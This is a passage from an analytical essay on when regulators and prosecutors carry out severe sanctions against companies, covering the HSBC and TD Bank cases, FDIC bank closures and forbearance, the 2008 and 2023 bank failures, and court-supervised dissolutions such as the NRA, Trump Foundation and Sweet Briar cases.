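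*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, drew on internal Treasury records that the committee obtained after issuing subpoenas. The staff found that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecuting the bank, but Attorney General Eric Holder and other senior officials overruled it because they feared the effect on the financial system. British officials had also intervened. The staff were investigating the other party's administration, the committee never adopted their findings, and the Justice Department had not handed over its own records of the decision. But Holder's Senate testimony in March 2013 supports the findings. He said of some very large institutions that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them," though two months later he told the House that people had misconstrued this remark.

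According to the staff, the evidence of danger was also weak. David Cohen, a Treasury official, testified that the Justice Department had asked how a criminal case against HSBC might affect the financial system, and that the Treasury had replied that it could not offer a meaningful assessment. So Holder and the other officials do not seem to have had a Treasury estimate that prosecution would do more harm than good. But prosecution carried a small or unknown chance of a disaster for which the public would have blamed them, and a settlement avoided that risk. HSBC appears to have understood the officials' incentive to settle. Holder gave the bank until November 14 to accept a "take-it-or-leave-it" deal, and the staff found that the bank won significant changes to the terms in the weeks after the deadline.

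Congress had tried to make this kind of leniency harder. Since 1992, section 93 of the banking title of the U.S. Code, *Violation of provisions of chapter*, has put a national bank's charter at risk if the bank is convicted of certain crimes. After a conviction for money laundering under either of two sections of the criminal code, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, must notify the bank of an intention to end its charter and schedule a hearing. After a conviction for a lesser offence against the reporting rules, the Comptroller may choose whether to do so. Even a laundering conviction does not end the charter automatically. The Comptroller must first weigh how much senior executives knew, what controls the bank had at the time and has added since, how far it cooperated, and whether local people would still have adequate banking services.

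TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, tested this law in 2024. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank and its American parent company pleaded guilty on October 10. The Department of Justice announced that TD was the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, and put the total penalties at about $3 billion. American Banker's *Warren slams DOJ for side-stepping tougher action against TD* explains that because the charge was conspiracy, the rule requiring a hearing on the bank's charter did not apply. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that a charge of money laundering itself would have forced the Comptroller to hold a hearing, and her office (2024) published a letter calling the choice of charges "absurd legal gymnastics."

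The prosecutors may have had other reasons for the charge. In its reply to Warren, the Department of Justice said that it consults bank regulators about the side effects of a case, especially when the target is a bank of global importance. Whatever the prosecutors' motive, the case shows a weakness in automatic triggers. Officials who do not want the consequence can often avoid the event that sets it off. Congress had removed the Comptroller's freedom to ignore a laundering conviction, which made the prosecutors' choice of charge decisive.

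The Comptroller's office did severely restrict TD's business without shutting it down. OCC (2024) capped the combined assets of TD's two American banks at their September 30, 2024 level and reserved the right to make the banks cut those assets by up to 7 percent if they missed their deadlines for reform.

TD Bank Group (2024) put the cap at $434 billion, so a 7 percent cut would be about $30 billion. The bank stressed that the cap did not apply to its Canadian or other global businesses and that customers would notice no interruption. Such a cap costs the owners more the longer it lasts, and regulators can tighten it without endangering depositors, so they could use it where they were unwilling to end a bank's charter.

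### What happens to companies after a conviction

Prosecutors are cautious because they believe convictions put companies out of business. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, checked this belief using a public database of convicted organizations and found that no publicly traded company failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the counts from an early draft. Of 51 convicted companies, 36 were still in business on the same stock exchange with no merger or change of name. Another 11 had merged or been bought on favorable terms. Four had failed, but Markoff judged that none did so because of the conviction.

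This is good evidence that an ordinary company can survive a conviction, but weaker evidence about the companies that prosecutors spared. Prosecutors were already steering fragile companies toward deferred prosecution agreements, so the convicted group probably contained an unusual number of likely survivors. The count also leaves out Andersen, a partnership with no publicly traded shares. The sample is small too. Even if the 51 companies had been chosen at random, a true failure rate of 2 percent would have produced no failures about a third of the time.

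Markoff allowed for part of this by asking whether a conviction would threaten a company's core business, as it did for an auditor that could no longer audit. Markoff would keep deferred prosecution for those companies and prosecute most of the others. BNP Paribas and TD Bank have since pleaded guilty and survived, although officials set the terms carefully in both cases. Alexander and Arlen argue in *Does Conviction Matter?* that companies replace managers and reform after a scandal whether or not a court convicts them. The conviction itself should therefore do little extra harm to their reputation, which is a reason to expect them to survive.

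If Markoff is right, prosecutors have less to fear from convicting a company, and their threat to do so should be more believable. But if nearly every company survives conviction, then conviction is an expensive penalty, paid mostly by shareholders, rather than a power to shut companies down.

### Whether an unused threat still works

Companies nevertheless seem to take the threat seriously. O'Sullivan (2022), in *Is the Corporate Criminal Enforcement Ecosystem Defensible?*, describes firms that investigate themselves, hand the results to prosecutors and accept years of outside supervision. The cosmetics company Avon spent about $350 million investigating a bribery case that it settled for $135 million. Walmart spent about $900 million on investigations and reforms in a case that ended with $282 million in penalties. O'Sullivan thinks companies do this because they expect a conviction to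 cost them even more. On this view, the threat works even though prosecutors seldom carry it out, because they have no reason to do so when a company gives in.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave this idea its best-known form in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, then warnings, fines and criminal charges, and the loss of a licence at the tip. The regulator starts at the bottom and moves up only when a company resists. Most companies cooperate near the base because they know harsher penalties could follow, so the penalty at the tip can be severe and still hardly ever used. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted many steps because a regulator whose only real penalty is revoking a licence will usually find it politically impossible to use.

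The backward reasoning of the chain-store story also applies if everybody knows that the regulator will never use the tip of the pyramid. A company facing the step just below the tip has nothing worse to fear, so that step works only if it hurts enough by itself and the regulator can impose it without the company's consent. If the company has to agree, it can refuse, and the same problem moves down to the next step. The effective top of the pyramid is therefore the highest penalty that the regulator is both able and willing to impose alone.

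For most American companies, that penalty is a conviction. Prosecutors can get one without the company's signature, which a deferred prosecution agreement requires. O'Sullivan compares getting a conviction to "shooting fish in a barrel" because a company is liable for almost any crime an employee commits on its behalf. A conviction is costly but survivable, so prosecutors can threaten it sincerely. The cooperation O'Sullivan describes therefore doesn't depend on a believable threat to shut the company down.

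Unlike a retailer, a bank or an auditor might lose the licence it needs to operate if it is convicted. Prosecutors are therefore as reluctant to convict such a company as to close it, and the most severe action they will take on their own is milder than it is for a retailer. HSBC still paid $1.92 billion, so the threat had some force even against a bank, because HSBC could not be certain that Holder would back down.

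Cooperating after getting caught is also different from obeying the law, and O'Sullivan doubts that the threat is close enough to deter the original crime. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, points out that even record fines seldom move a company's share price. The managers who make the decisions usually escape punishment too. Prosecutors charged individuals in connection with only 134 of the 497 deferred or non-prosecution agreements they made with organizations from 2001 to 2018, about 27 percent. In terms of the earlier model, leaders have to be deterred by their own loss, which may be close to nothing even when the company's is large.

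The pyramid also depends on prosecutors moving up it when a company offends again, and their record is poor. The British bank Standard Chartered signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2012 over sanctions violations. Two years later, prosecutors reopened the case to find out whether the bank had hidden the extent of its wrongdoing. The bank accepted a three-year extension of the agreement and, according to Werle, paid nothing more. Werle also cites Brandon Garrett's finding that prosecutors rarely declare an agreement broken when a company commits new crimes.

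The Boeing case shows how hard it is for prosecutors to follow through when a company breaks a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing is a major military supplier and one of two companies that make most of the world's large airliners. It signed such an agreement in 2021 over two crashes that killed 346 people. In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the terms of the plea that December. Under a new administration, the department then settled for an agreement not to prosecute, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge, leaving the government without a conviction.

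### Policy in 2025 and 2026

*Corporate Crime and Punishment* describes a decade in which companies became less likely to face prosecution but paid larger fines when they did. Total corporate penalties then fell too, from $14.15 billion in the last years of the Obama administration to $3.4 billion in the first 20 months of the Trump administration that followed, according to a comparison O'Sullivan cites.

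In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told prosecutors that not all corporate misconduct calls for a federal criminal case. The division promised not to charge a company that reports its own crime promptly, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, if there are no aggravating circumstances. Earlier policy had offered such a company only a presumption against charges. In March 2026 the department adopted a similar policy for nearly all its criminal cases against companies.

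A firm promise of leniency makes it safer to confess, which ought to help with the problem Werle identified. But a company that escapes charges by confessing still has to give up its illegal profits. In Werle's example, a bank that confesses loses $500 million. If it keeps quiet, it has a one-in-ten chance of losing the same $500 million plus a $2 billion fine, for an expected loss of $250 million. The bank therefore does better to keep quiet unless the government becomes more likely to catch it, more willing to impose a fine above $2 billion, or ready to prosecute its managers.

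## How bank regulators close banks, and why they spare some

While American prosecutors were sparing large banks, bank regulators were closing hundreds of small ones. Liu and Ngo (2013), in *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure*, count 3,995 bank failures in the United States between 1934 and 2012. In all but 593, the bank lost its charter and stopped operating. Banking is the only industry where regulators routinely close whole companies, so it is the best place to learn what makes a shutdown power usable.

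### An ordinary closure

On Friday, November 27, 2026, the Comptroller of the Currency closed United Fidelity Bank of Indiana, which had nearly $6 billion in assets, as McGreevy reported in *Feds shut down $6B bank in largest financial shuttering in 3 years* (2026). By Saturday morning, its 22 branches carried the buyer's name, according to Ehsan's *A $5.9 Billion Bank Failed on Black Friday* (2026). United Fidelity was the seventh American bank to fail that year.

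A sale can happen this fast because officials prepare it in secret. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees deposits, generally up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, from a fund that banks pay into. The FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* describes the usual steps:

1. The authority that chartered the bank, either the Comptroller or a state agency, warns the FDIC that the bank may fail. If the bank is running out of capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first), the rest generally takes 90 days or less. If depositors are pulling out their cash, there is much less time.
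2. The FDIC values the bank's loans, puts its records in a confidential online data room, and invites healthy banks to bid. The failing bank can keep looking for new investors, and the FDIC calls off the sale if it finds them.
3. Bidders send in sealed offers. The FDIC has to choose whatever costs the insurance fund least, even if that means paying off the insured depositors and selling the loans itself.
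4. The chartering authority closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The receiver takes over the powers of the stockholders, directors and officers, and can transfer the bank's property without anybody's consent. Courts can review its decisions only in limited circumstances.
5. The branches reopen under the buyer's name. Whatever the receiver recovers from the remaining assets goes to depositors and the FDIC, then to general creditors, and last to shareholders, who usually get nothing.

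Resolution is the planned closing of a failed bank by an authority that keeps its essential services running. When Illinois closed Metropolitan Capital Bank & Trust in early 2026, the FDIC (2026) told customers that the bank's only office would reopen on Monday as a branch of another bank and that they need not do anything. Larger depositors do not always fare as well. In a Georgia closure that spring, the buyer took on "substantially all" of the insured deposits, according to American Banker's *Georgia lender's demise marks second bank fails this year* (2026).

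In the earlier model's terms, the overseer's cost c is low because few voters lose money or even have to change banks. The share of harm prevented, q, is high because taking a bank away from its owners stops them from losing more of other people's money.

### Why Congress wanted to remove discretion

Regulators have often waited too long anyway. Choosing not to use a power whose conditions have been met is called forbearance. The best-known American case is the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loans, also called thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money for decades at fixed rates. When interest rates rose, many became insolvent. Their insurance fund didn't have enough money to pay off all the depositors, so regulators let insolvent thrifts stay open. The owners had nothing left to lose and would keep any profits, so they had a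 strong incentive to take big risks. The cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

*Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares states where regulators showed more forbearance with states where they showed less. States with more forbearance had more lending and real estate activity at first, but their credit and output fell more after forbearance ended in 1989.

Politicians also got involved. Liu and Ngo recount how five senators intervened in a federal investigation of Lincoln Savings, whose chairman, Charles Keating, had given them $1.3 million in political contributions. Lincoln collapsed in 1989, costing the government more than $3 billion.

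Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which ties what regulators must do to how much capital a bank has left. The simplest of its measures compares capital with total assets:

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
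| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Regulators must go further, for example by forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

The 90-day deadline has exceptions. A regulator can take a different action if the FDIC agrees that it would work better, though the law limits this option after about nine months. Congress also let the FDIC itself close a critically undercapitalized bank that has no adequate plan to recover, which gave the power to a second agency, whose own fund covers the losses from any delay. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* (Kahn and Santos, 2015) discusses another part of the law, which penalized the Federal Reserve for lending to weak banks that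 later failed. All of these provisions discourage officials from tolerating a weak bank when they might prefer to do so.

The trigger is only as reliable as the bank's accounts. A bank that closes with 2 percent of its capital left should cost the insurance fund very little, but the FDIC expects to lose $1.83 billion on United Fidelity, or about 31 cents for every dollar of assets. Some of that loss may come from selling in a hurry, but its size suggests the bank's loans had been worth much less than their book value.

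The law did not stop politicians from intervening either. In January 2009 the FDIC tried to seize AmTrust, a Cleveland thrift that had missed a deadline to raise capital. According to Liu and Ngo, a congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to block the seizure. The FDIC took over the thrift 11 months later, when its common equity was $667 million lower than a year earlier. The failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion.

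Some evidence suggests that regulators have improved. Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015), in *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, used regulators' past decisions to estimate their motives. They found that regulators delayed closures partly because they wanted to put off costs and were reluctant to close the largest and smallest troubled banks. These patterns had disappeared in the failures of 2008 to 2012.

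### When closing is worth it to the regulator

A regulator that is neither weak nor corrupt may still tolerate a reckless bank. *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (Mailath and Mester, 1994) shows this with a game, which the University of Copenhagen's *Economics of Banking Lecture 18* (2025) presents in compact form. A bank invests its deposits twice, each time choosing a safe loan or a risky one that is worse on average but pays the owners more if it succeeds. After the first choice, the regulator either closes the bank, which doesn't undo the first loan, or lets it continue. The regulator covers any depositors' losses and pays a fixed cost if the bank closes, whether at that point or later.

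Suppose the deposits are $100 million each time, the safe loan earns $5 million, and the risky loan earns $50 million half the time and otherwise loses everything. The bank starts with the risky loan. If it stays open, its owners will choose the safe loan next, because they don't want to risk any winnings from the first loan.

If the regulator closes the bank at once, the expected loss is $50 million on deposits plus the full closing cost. If the bank stays open, there is a one-in-two chance of losing $95 million (the first loan less the profit on the second) and paying the closing cost, so the expected loss is $47.5 million plus half the closing cost. The regulator should therefore leave the bank open even if closing it is free, which means the bank can gamble once without fear of being closed.

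If the risky loan's chance of success rises to 60 percent, the owners would rather gamble again. Closing the bank may then be worthwhile, but only if the closure costs less than about $44 million.

Under these formulas, a regulator who looks only at future costs can also be harder on a careful bank than on a reckless one. If closing a bank costs between about $44 million and $63 million, the regulator will spare a bank that has already gambled but close one that has so far been careful and is about to gamble for the first time. Closing the careful bank prevents an expected loss of $38 million on deposits, while closing the reckless one prevents only $16 million, because a second gamble might win back part of what the first one lost.

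Real regulators have other reasons to wait. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) mention that acting early can hurt reputations, cause political trouble and strain budgets in the short term, and that regulators may want to hide past poor supervision. Closing a bank can amount to admitting that its supervisor missed something.

### When many banks are weak

An ordinary closure needs a healthy bank to buy the failed one. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, worked out what happens when there isn't one. Their basic model has two banks, each lending to one of two industries. They assume that a bank is worth more when other bankers own it than when outside investors do.

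Suppose a failed bank is worth 100 to another bank and 70 to outsiders, and rescuing it costs the public 20. If one of two banks fails, the other buys it and nothing is wasted. If both fail, selling them to outsiders wastes 30 on each, so the regulator rescues them. The bankers can expect this, and by lending to the same industry, they make it more likely that their banks will fail together and be rescued.

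The regulator could discourage this by promising never to rescue anyone, but once both banks had failed, rescuing them would cost less than keeping the promise. It could also rescue the banks and take most of the owners' shares. If the owners expected to lose enough, each bank would try to survive so that it could buy the other. But Acharya and Yorulmazer also assume that owners left with too small a stake will run the bank for their private benefit, which limits how much the regulator can take.

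In a model with one large and one small bank, the small bank copies the large one. It can't afford to buy the large bank if that fails, and it is more likely to be rescued if they fail together. Even small banks can be safe from closure if enough of them get into trouble at once. This differs from the usual too-big-to-fail problem, in which people expect the state to rescue a firm because its collapse would hurt so many others.

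Brown and Dinç, in *Too Many to Fail*, looked for this effect in the ten largest banks of each of 21 emerging-market countries from 1994 to 2000. They estimated each bank's chance of failing at a given time if it had survived until then, allowing for the possibility that another bank would buy it first. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks, and were quicker to act against a bad bank when the country's other banks were sound. A bank's failure rate was about 15 to 40 percent higher when the health of the other banks was at the 75th percentile than when it was at the 25th.

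The result held after they controlled for the bank's own capital and income, its size, the state of the economy, and financial crises. They found no sign that governments were holding back because other banks had lent to the failing one. The effect was stronger in countries with large budget deficits, which suggests that governments were putting off the expense of stepping in. Data on bad loans were missing for more than half of the observations, so some banks that looked equally sick may not have been. The study also covers only takeovers and closures, so a government that did neither may still have taken milder steps.

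Even the governments that acted seldom shut a bank down. In 34 of the 40 cases they took it over and kept running it.

Using the same data, Brown and Dinç had earlier found that governments were less likely to act against a failing bank before an election. Liu and Ngo found something similar in the United States, where a state-chartered bank was about 45 percent less likely to fail in the year before an election for governor. The reduction more than doubled when the governor's party controlled both houses of the legislature. The raw counts hardly differ, with 941 failures in the 12 months before these elections and 963 in the 12 months after. But those counts include federally chartered banks, which governors don't control, and the failures are concentrated in two big crises. The 45 percent figure therefore depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of elections from other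 influences.

Forbearance in bad times may sometimes be good policy. Kasa and Spiegel, in *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*, point out that a regulator often can't tell whether a bank is reckless or unlucky. If every bank is doing badly, bad luck is more likely. Closing banks that fall far behind the average can get the same effort from bankers as a fixed threshold, at less expense to taxpayers. In data on more than 12,000 American banks from 1992 to 1997, they found that closures depended on how other banks in the state were doing, although the 1991 law says nothing about comparing banks. Schilling (2022), in *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, adds that a regulator known to step in quickly may cause depositors to run sooner.

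But neither argument helps much if a whole industry is reckless at the same time. A regulator who judges companies only against each other won't notice the danger they share.

### Lehman Brothers and AIG

The phrase "too big to fail" became popular after the government rescued Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, in 1984. The economist Dymski distinguishes a single rescue from a policy of rescuing big banks. The policy does more damage because lenders who expect a rescue stop worrying about what a bank does with their money.

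In September 2008, American officials tried to show that they had no policy of rescuing large financial firms. Lehman Brothers was an investment bank, so the FDIC had no authority to resolve it. The Federal Reserve had helped JPMorgan buy another investment bank, Bear Stearns, that March. This time officials would not put in public money, and no buyer would go ahead without it. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG in return for almost 80 percent of the company.

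Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, said that the law required good collateral for a loan, and that AIG had it and Lehman did not. The economist Laurence Ball later went through the records and concluded that Lehman had enough collateral and that officials had never seriously checked. Whoever is right, the panic after Lehman's bankruptcy made another collapse look much more dangerous than it had a few days before.

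Everyone learned from Lehman's failure how much damage a failure could do, and officials did not gain the reputation for toughness that Kreps and Wilson's model would predict. In *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, Calomiris and Khan (2015) describe how officials became convinced that rescuing firms one at a time was no longer enough. Congress approved a $700 billion program within weeks. The Cato Institute complains that officials moved to protect all the large institutions without any serious analysis of the risks.

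Size mattered, but so did having a buyer and an overseer with the legal power to sell the firm. Unlike Lehman, Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $307 billion in assets, had both. Regulators closed it ten days after Lehman's bankruptcy, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan the same day at no cost to the insurance fund. It is still the largest bank failure in American history.

Congress tried to fill the gap in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires the largest financial companies to write resolution plans, or "living wills," explaining how they could go through bankruptcy quickly without wrecking the financial system. If bankruptcy would be too dangerous, the FDIC can take over the company and wind it up. American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail* concludes that the act has reduced but not eliminated the belief that the government will rescue big firms.

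### Two banks in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets and served mostly technology companies, whose deposits were far above the insurance limit. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and by the next morning they had asked for about $100 billion more. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10.

Prompt corrective action had played no part because the bank still counted as well capitalized. Its bonds had lost enough value to wipe out roughly all of its capital, but accounting rules let it ignore most of that loss. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but not forced the bank to fix them.

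By law, the uninsured depositors should have waited to see what the receiver could recover. On Sunday, March 12, the government used an exception for threats to the whole financial system and protected all of them. Shareholders still lost their investment, and the top managers lost their jobs. Protecting the depositors made it much easier to close the bank, but it also gave large depositors less reason to care where they put their money next time.

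A week later, Switzerland chose not to use its detailed plan for resolving Credit Suisse. The plan would have wiped out the shareholders and turned some of the bank's debts into new capital. Instead, on March 19, the government arranged for a rival, UBS, to buy the bank for 3 billion francs. An emergency decree removed the shareholders' right to vote on the merger, and the state agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Swiss regulator said the plan was ready but the merger was less risky.

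Critics replied that the plan had been written for exactly this situation. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later concluded that resolution had been a workable alternative, although it found legal problems that still needed fixing. It is hard to say the Swiss were wrong, since nobody had ever resolved a bank of that kind and they had a Swiss buyer available. But the decision made the next threat of resolution less credible. UBS is now the country's only global bank, with assets about twice the size of the Swiss economy, and no other Swiss bank could buy it.

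American regulators have since put more effort into finding buyers. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explain that the FDIC relaxed its rules for large banks' resolution plans in April 2025 to focus on the information it would need to sell a bank over a weekend or run it briefly while looking for a buyer. The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, called the rules on who may bid "too restrictive when it comes to large failures," according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). More bidders would make closures easier, but if the biggest banks keep winning the bids, the next failure could be harder to deal with.

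### A bank closed from abroad

The fall of ABLV, Latvia's third-largest bank, shows how much a regulator's willingness to act against a bank depends on who would bear the cost of its failure. In February 2018 the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau accused ABLV of large-scale money laundering, which it denied, and proposed to cut it off from the American banking system. The proposal still had to go through public comment, but ABLV relied on dollar payments for foreign customers, and depositors began withdrawing their money at once. The European Central Bank soon declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail, and within two weeks of the US announcement the bank's shareholders voted to liquidate it.

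The American officials had no legal power to close a Latvian bank, but they controlled something it needed to operate. Almost everyone who would suffer from its collapse lived outside the United States, so the officials' c was close to zero. With HSBC, by contrast, the same government had feared for its own financial system. After the closure in Latvia, the country pushed its other banks to give up much of their business with foreign shell companies, so the closure probably influenced the rest of the industry.

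A low c can be harmful, because an overseer who loses nothing by closing a company has little reason to check whether the evidence is good enough. ABLV collapsed before a court had tested the accusations against it.

### Companies without depositors

Empty threats are a problem outside banking too. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013) models firms in general, whose managers work harder because slacking might lead to a costly bankruptcy. A well-meaning government would like to promise not to interfere, but it has the same trouble keeping its promise as bank regulators do. Election timing and the shortage of buyers in a bad year could also affect other industries.

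Some of the FDIC's advantages could be copied elsewhere. A legislature could let an overseer prepare for a closure and act without the company's consent, with a second agency ready to step in if the first hesitates. It could also make companies pay into a fund for the people a closure would hurt. The fund would serve some of the purposes of deposit insurance, and if it also had to pay for harm caused by delay, its managers would have a reason to act early.

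The trigger is harder to copy. Capital is a flawed measure, but regulators collect it every quarter, and it is closely related to the harm they want to prevent. Few other dangers have a comparable measure. A company that sells software or runs laboratories could be both highly profitable and extremely dangerous.

The weekend sale may not work at all outside banking. It works for banks because the danger comes from who runs the bank and how little of their own money is at stake, so a new owner with plenty of capital can remove the danger and keep the branches open. If the danger comes from the work itself, a competitor that buys the company on Friday will start the same work again on Monday. The overseer would have to stop the work instead, and customers and employees would then suffer the losses that a bank closure is designed to prevent.

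## When courts and dependants prevent a dissolution

The FDIC can sell a failed bank over a weekend because it needs no judge's permission and most depositors hardly notice. Few other overseers have both advantages. An attorney general who wants to dissolve an organization usually has to persuade a court, and the members, students or donors who depend on it may fight the dissolution. An overseer can therefore fail to carry out a threat even when it is fully willing to do so.

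### What an attorney general has to prove

In 1890 New York's highest court upheld the dissolution of the North River Sugar Refining Company, which had joined a trust that combined separate refiners. The court said dissolution required misconduct that "has produced, or tends to produce, injury to the public." Quarrels inside a company did not count, because ordinary lawsuits could settle them. In 1994 a New York appeals court restated the test as "a grave, substantial and continuing abuse, involving a public rather than a private right."

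*People of the State of New York v. National Rifle Association*, a 2022 court opinion published on FindLaw, reviews the cases that met this test. Many involved companies that cheated the public. One firm advertised floor-waxing jobs, but its main purpose was to sell applicants overpriced waxing machines. Another tricked small-business owners, some of them disabled or new immigrants, into unfair leases for card-payment equipment. Other cases involved shams, such as a corporation that served as a front for a pedophile organization.

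Even if an attorney general proves everything the statute lists, the judge may refuse to dissolve the organization, and usually will refuse if a lesser remedy would deal with the problem. The earlier model helps explain why. Suppose an organization's expected harm is 100. Removing its executives would prevent 80 of that at a cost of 5, and dissolving it would prevent 95 at a cost of 40. Dissolution has a net benefit of 55, so it looks justified if the only alternative is to do nothing, but removing the executives has a net benefit of 75.

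### The National Rifle Association

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA) in August 2020. The NRA is a gun-rights group with about five million members, and New York had chartered it in 1871. James accused the NRA's leader, Wayne LaPierre, and other executives of spending the group's money on themselves. The complaint alleged that in four years the NRA had spent over $1 million on private flights that LaPierre was not on. James also asked the court to remove LaPierre and make the executives repay the money.

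The NRA first tried to escape New York's authority by filing for bankruptcy in Texas in January 2021, using a shell company it had recently set up there. At the same time, it announced that it was in its strongest financial condition in years. LaPierre called the plan "dumping New York." A bankruptcy judge dismissed the case that May, after a 12-day trial, because the NRA had filed it to gain an advantage over James.

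On March 2, 2022, Justice Joel Cohen dismissed James's claims for dissolution. He ruled before trial, when a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so James did not lose for lack of evidence. Cohen reasoned that even if the executives had done everything alleged in the complaint, the main victims were the NRA and its members, and the organization could carry on its lawful work without those executives. Dissolving it might also interfere with the members' freedom of speech and association. Cohen thought this risk alone would not rule out dissolution, but that dissolution "should be the last option, not the first."

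James had argued that the law allows the dissolution of genuine charities as well as shams. Cohen agreed that an attorney general may ask for dissolution whenever a charity breaks the law, but not that a court must then grant it. The complaint also made Cohen's conclusion easier to reach, because the more it alleged that LaPierre had robbed the NRA, the stronger the case became for removing him and leaving the NRA alone.

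The ruling would have been hard to predict with much confidence. New York Business Divorce's *New York Judge Spares NRA Corporate Death Penalty* (2022) notes that there are few dissolution cases about nonprofits, and that most of the important ones Cohen cited were between 60 and 130 years old.

The rest of the lawsuit went ahead. LaPierre resigned in January 2024, and the next month a jury ordered him to repay more than $4 million. James got much of what she sued for without a dissolution, but it took three and a half years, which would be far too slow for a fast-growing danger.

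### The Trump Foundation

The same office had already succeeded in dissolving a charity. In June 2018 James's predecessor, Barbara Underwood, sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation, then-President Trump and three of his adult children. The suit alleged that the foundation's assets had been used to settle legal obligations and promote Trump's campaign and businesses, according to the ABA Journal's *Trump Foundation agrees to dissolve after suit claimed its assets promoted campaign*.

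That November, Justice Saliann Scarpulla let the dissolution claims proceed and urged the two sides to settle. In December they agreed to dissolve the foundation under the court's supervision. *People of the State of New York v. Trump* (2019), a decision of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, records how the case ended. The remaining $1.78 million went to eight charities. Scarpulla ordered Trump to pay them another $2 million because campaign staff had run a 2016 fundraiser for veterans and chosen who received the money. Trump also accepted conditions on running any other charity in New York, including a majority of independent directors.

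The Trump Foundation's closure is weak evidence that an attorney general can dissolve an organization against its will. The foundation had no employees, and other charities could spend its money just as well. Katersky (2018), in *Embattled Trump Foundation forced to shut down after ‘egregious pattern of illegality’*, reports that the foundation had already tried to dissolve on its own terms. The lawsuit mainly gave Underwood's office control over how it closed and where the money went. Even so, reaching an agreement took six months, and settling what Trump owed took another 11.

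### Sweet Briar College

Sweet Briar, a women's college in Virginia, was overseen by its own board, which wanted to close it because of money rather than misconduct. On March 3, 2015, the directors announced that the college would shut permanently that summer. *The Will to Prevail* (Hurd, 2016), an account by lawyers who fought the closure, reports that the board cited falling enrollment and an endowment of $84 million, about a third of what the college needed. According to NPR (2015), nearly 145 students were about to graduate and close to 400 would have to go elsewhere.

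NBC Washington's *Court Temporarily Blocks Closure of Sweet Briar College* explains that the college's leaders believed they could close it without a court's approval because it was a corporation, while their opponents said that it was a trust and that a court could review the decision. Ellen Bowyer, the attorney for the surrounding county, sued in the state's name. She also argued that the college had raised money to operate and could not lawfully spend it on closing. Some of the faculty sued separately, and alumnae formed a group, Saving Sweet Briar, to raise money.

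In April a judge barred the college for 60 days from using money raised for operations to close itself, but refused some of what Bowyer had asked for. Bowyer appealed. On June 9 the Supreme Court of Virginia held in *Commonwealth of Virginia v. Sweet Briar Institute* (2015) that the judge was wrong to think trust law could never apply to a corporation. It sent the case back and extended the order to June 24. The justices did not decide whether Sweet Briar was a trust, or even whether a county attorney had the authority to bring the case.

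The two sides settled 11 days later. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2015), the alumnae promised $12 million for the coming year, and Virginia's attorney general, Mark Herring, agreed to lift restrictions on $16 million of the endowment. The president and at least 13 directors were to resign, and the plaintiffs' nominees would control the new board. Herring had brokered the deal, although C-VILLE Weekly's *Supreme Court ruling opens door for new leadership at Sweet Briar* described the June 9 decision as a rebuke of his own arguments. A judge approved the settlement on June 22, less than four months after the board's announcement.

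No court had ruled the closure unlawful. Its opponents needed only enough legal doubt to delay it while they raised money, and they then replaced the overseer. The directors could not have foreseen this from the college's own documents. Someone who only reads the documents and counts the votes can overlook an outsider with a plausible lawsuit.

The directors may also have been wrong about the college, which was still teaching students a decade later. The delay gave their opponents time to show that more money was available than the board had thought. A right to challenge a closure can protect people from an overseer's mistake, but it can also protect an organization that ought to close.

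### ITT Technical Institute

The US Department of Education could not dissolve ITT Technical Institute, a chain of for-profit colleges, but it decided whether ITT's students could pay with federal grants and loans. Fortune (2016) put this aid at about $578 million in 2015, or 68 percent of the company's revenue.

On August 25, 2016, the department stopped ITT from enrolling new students with federal aid. It also limited executives' pay and told the company to increase its letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company can't. Bidwell reports that ITT had 30 days to raise the amount from about $93 million to about $247 million. ITT closed all its campuses 12 days after the announcement and filed for bankruptcy 10 days after that.

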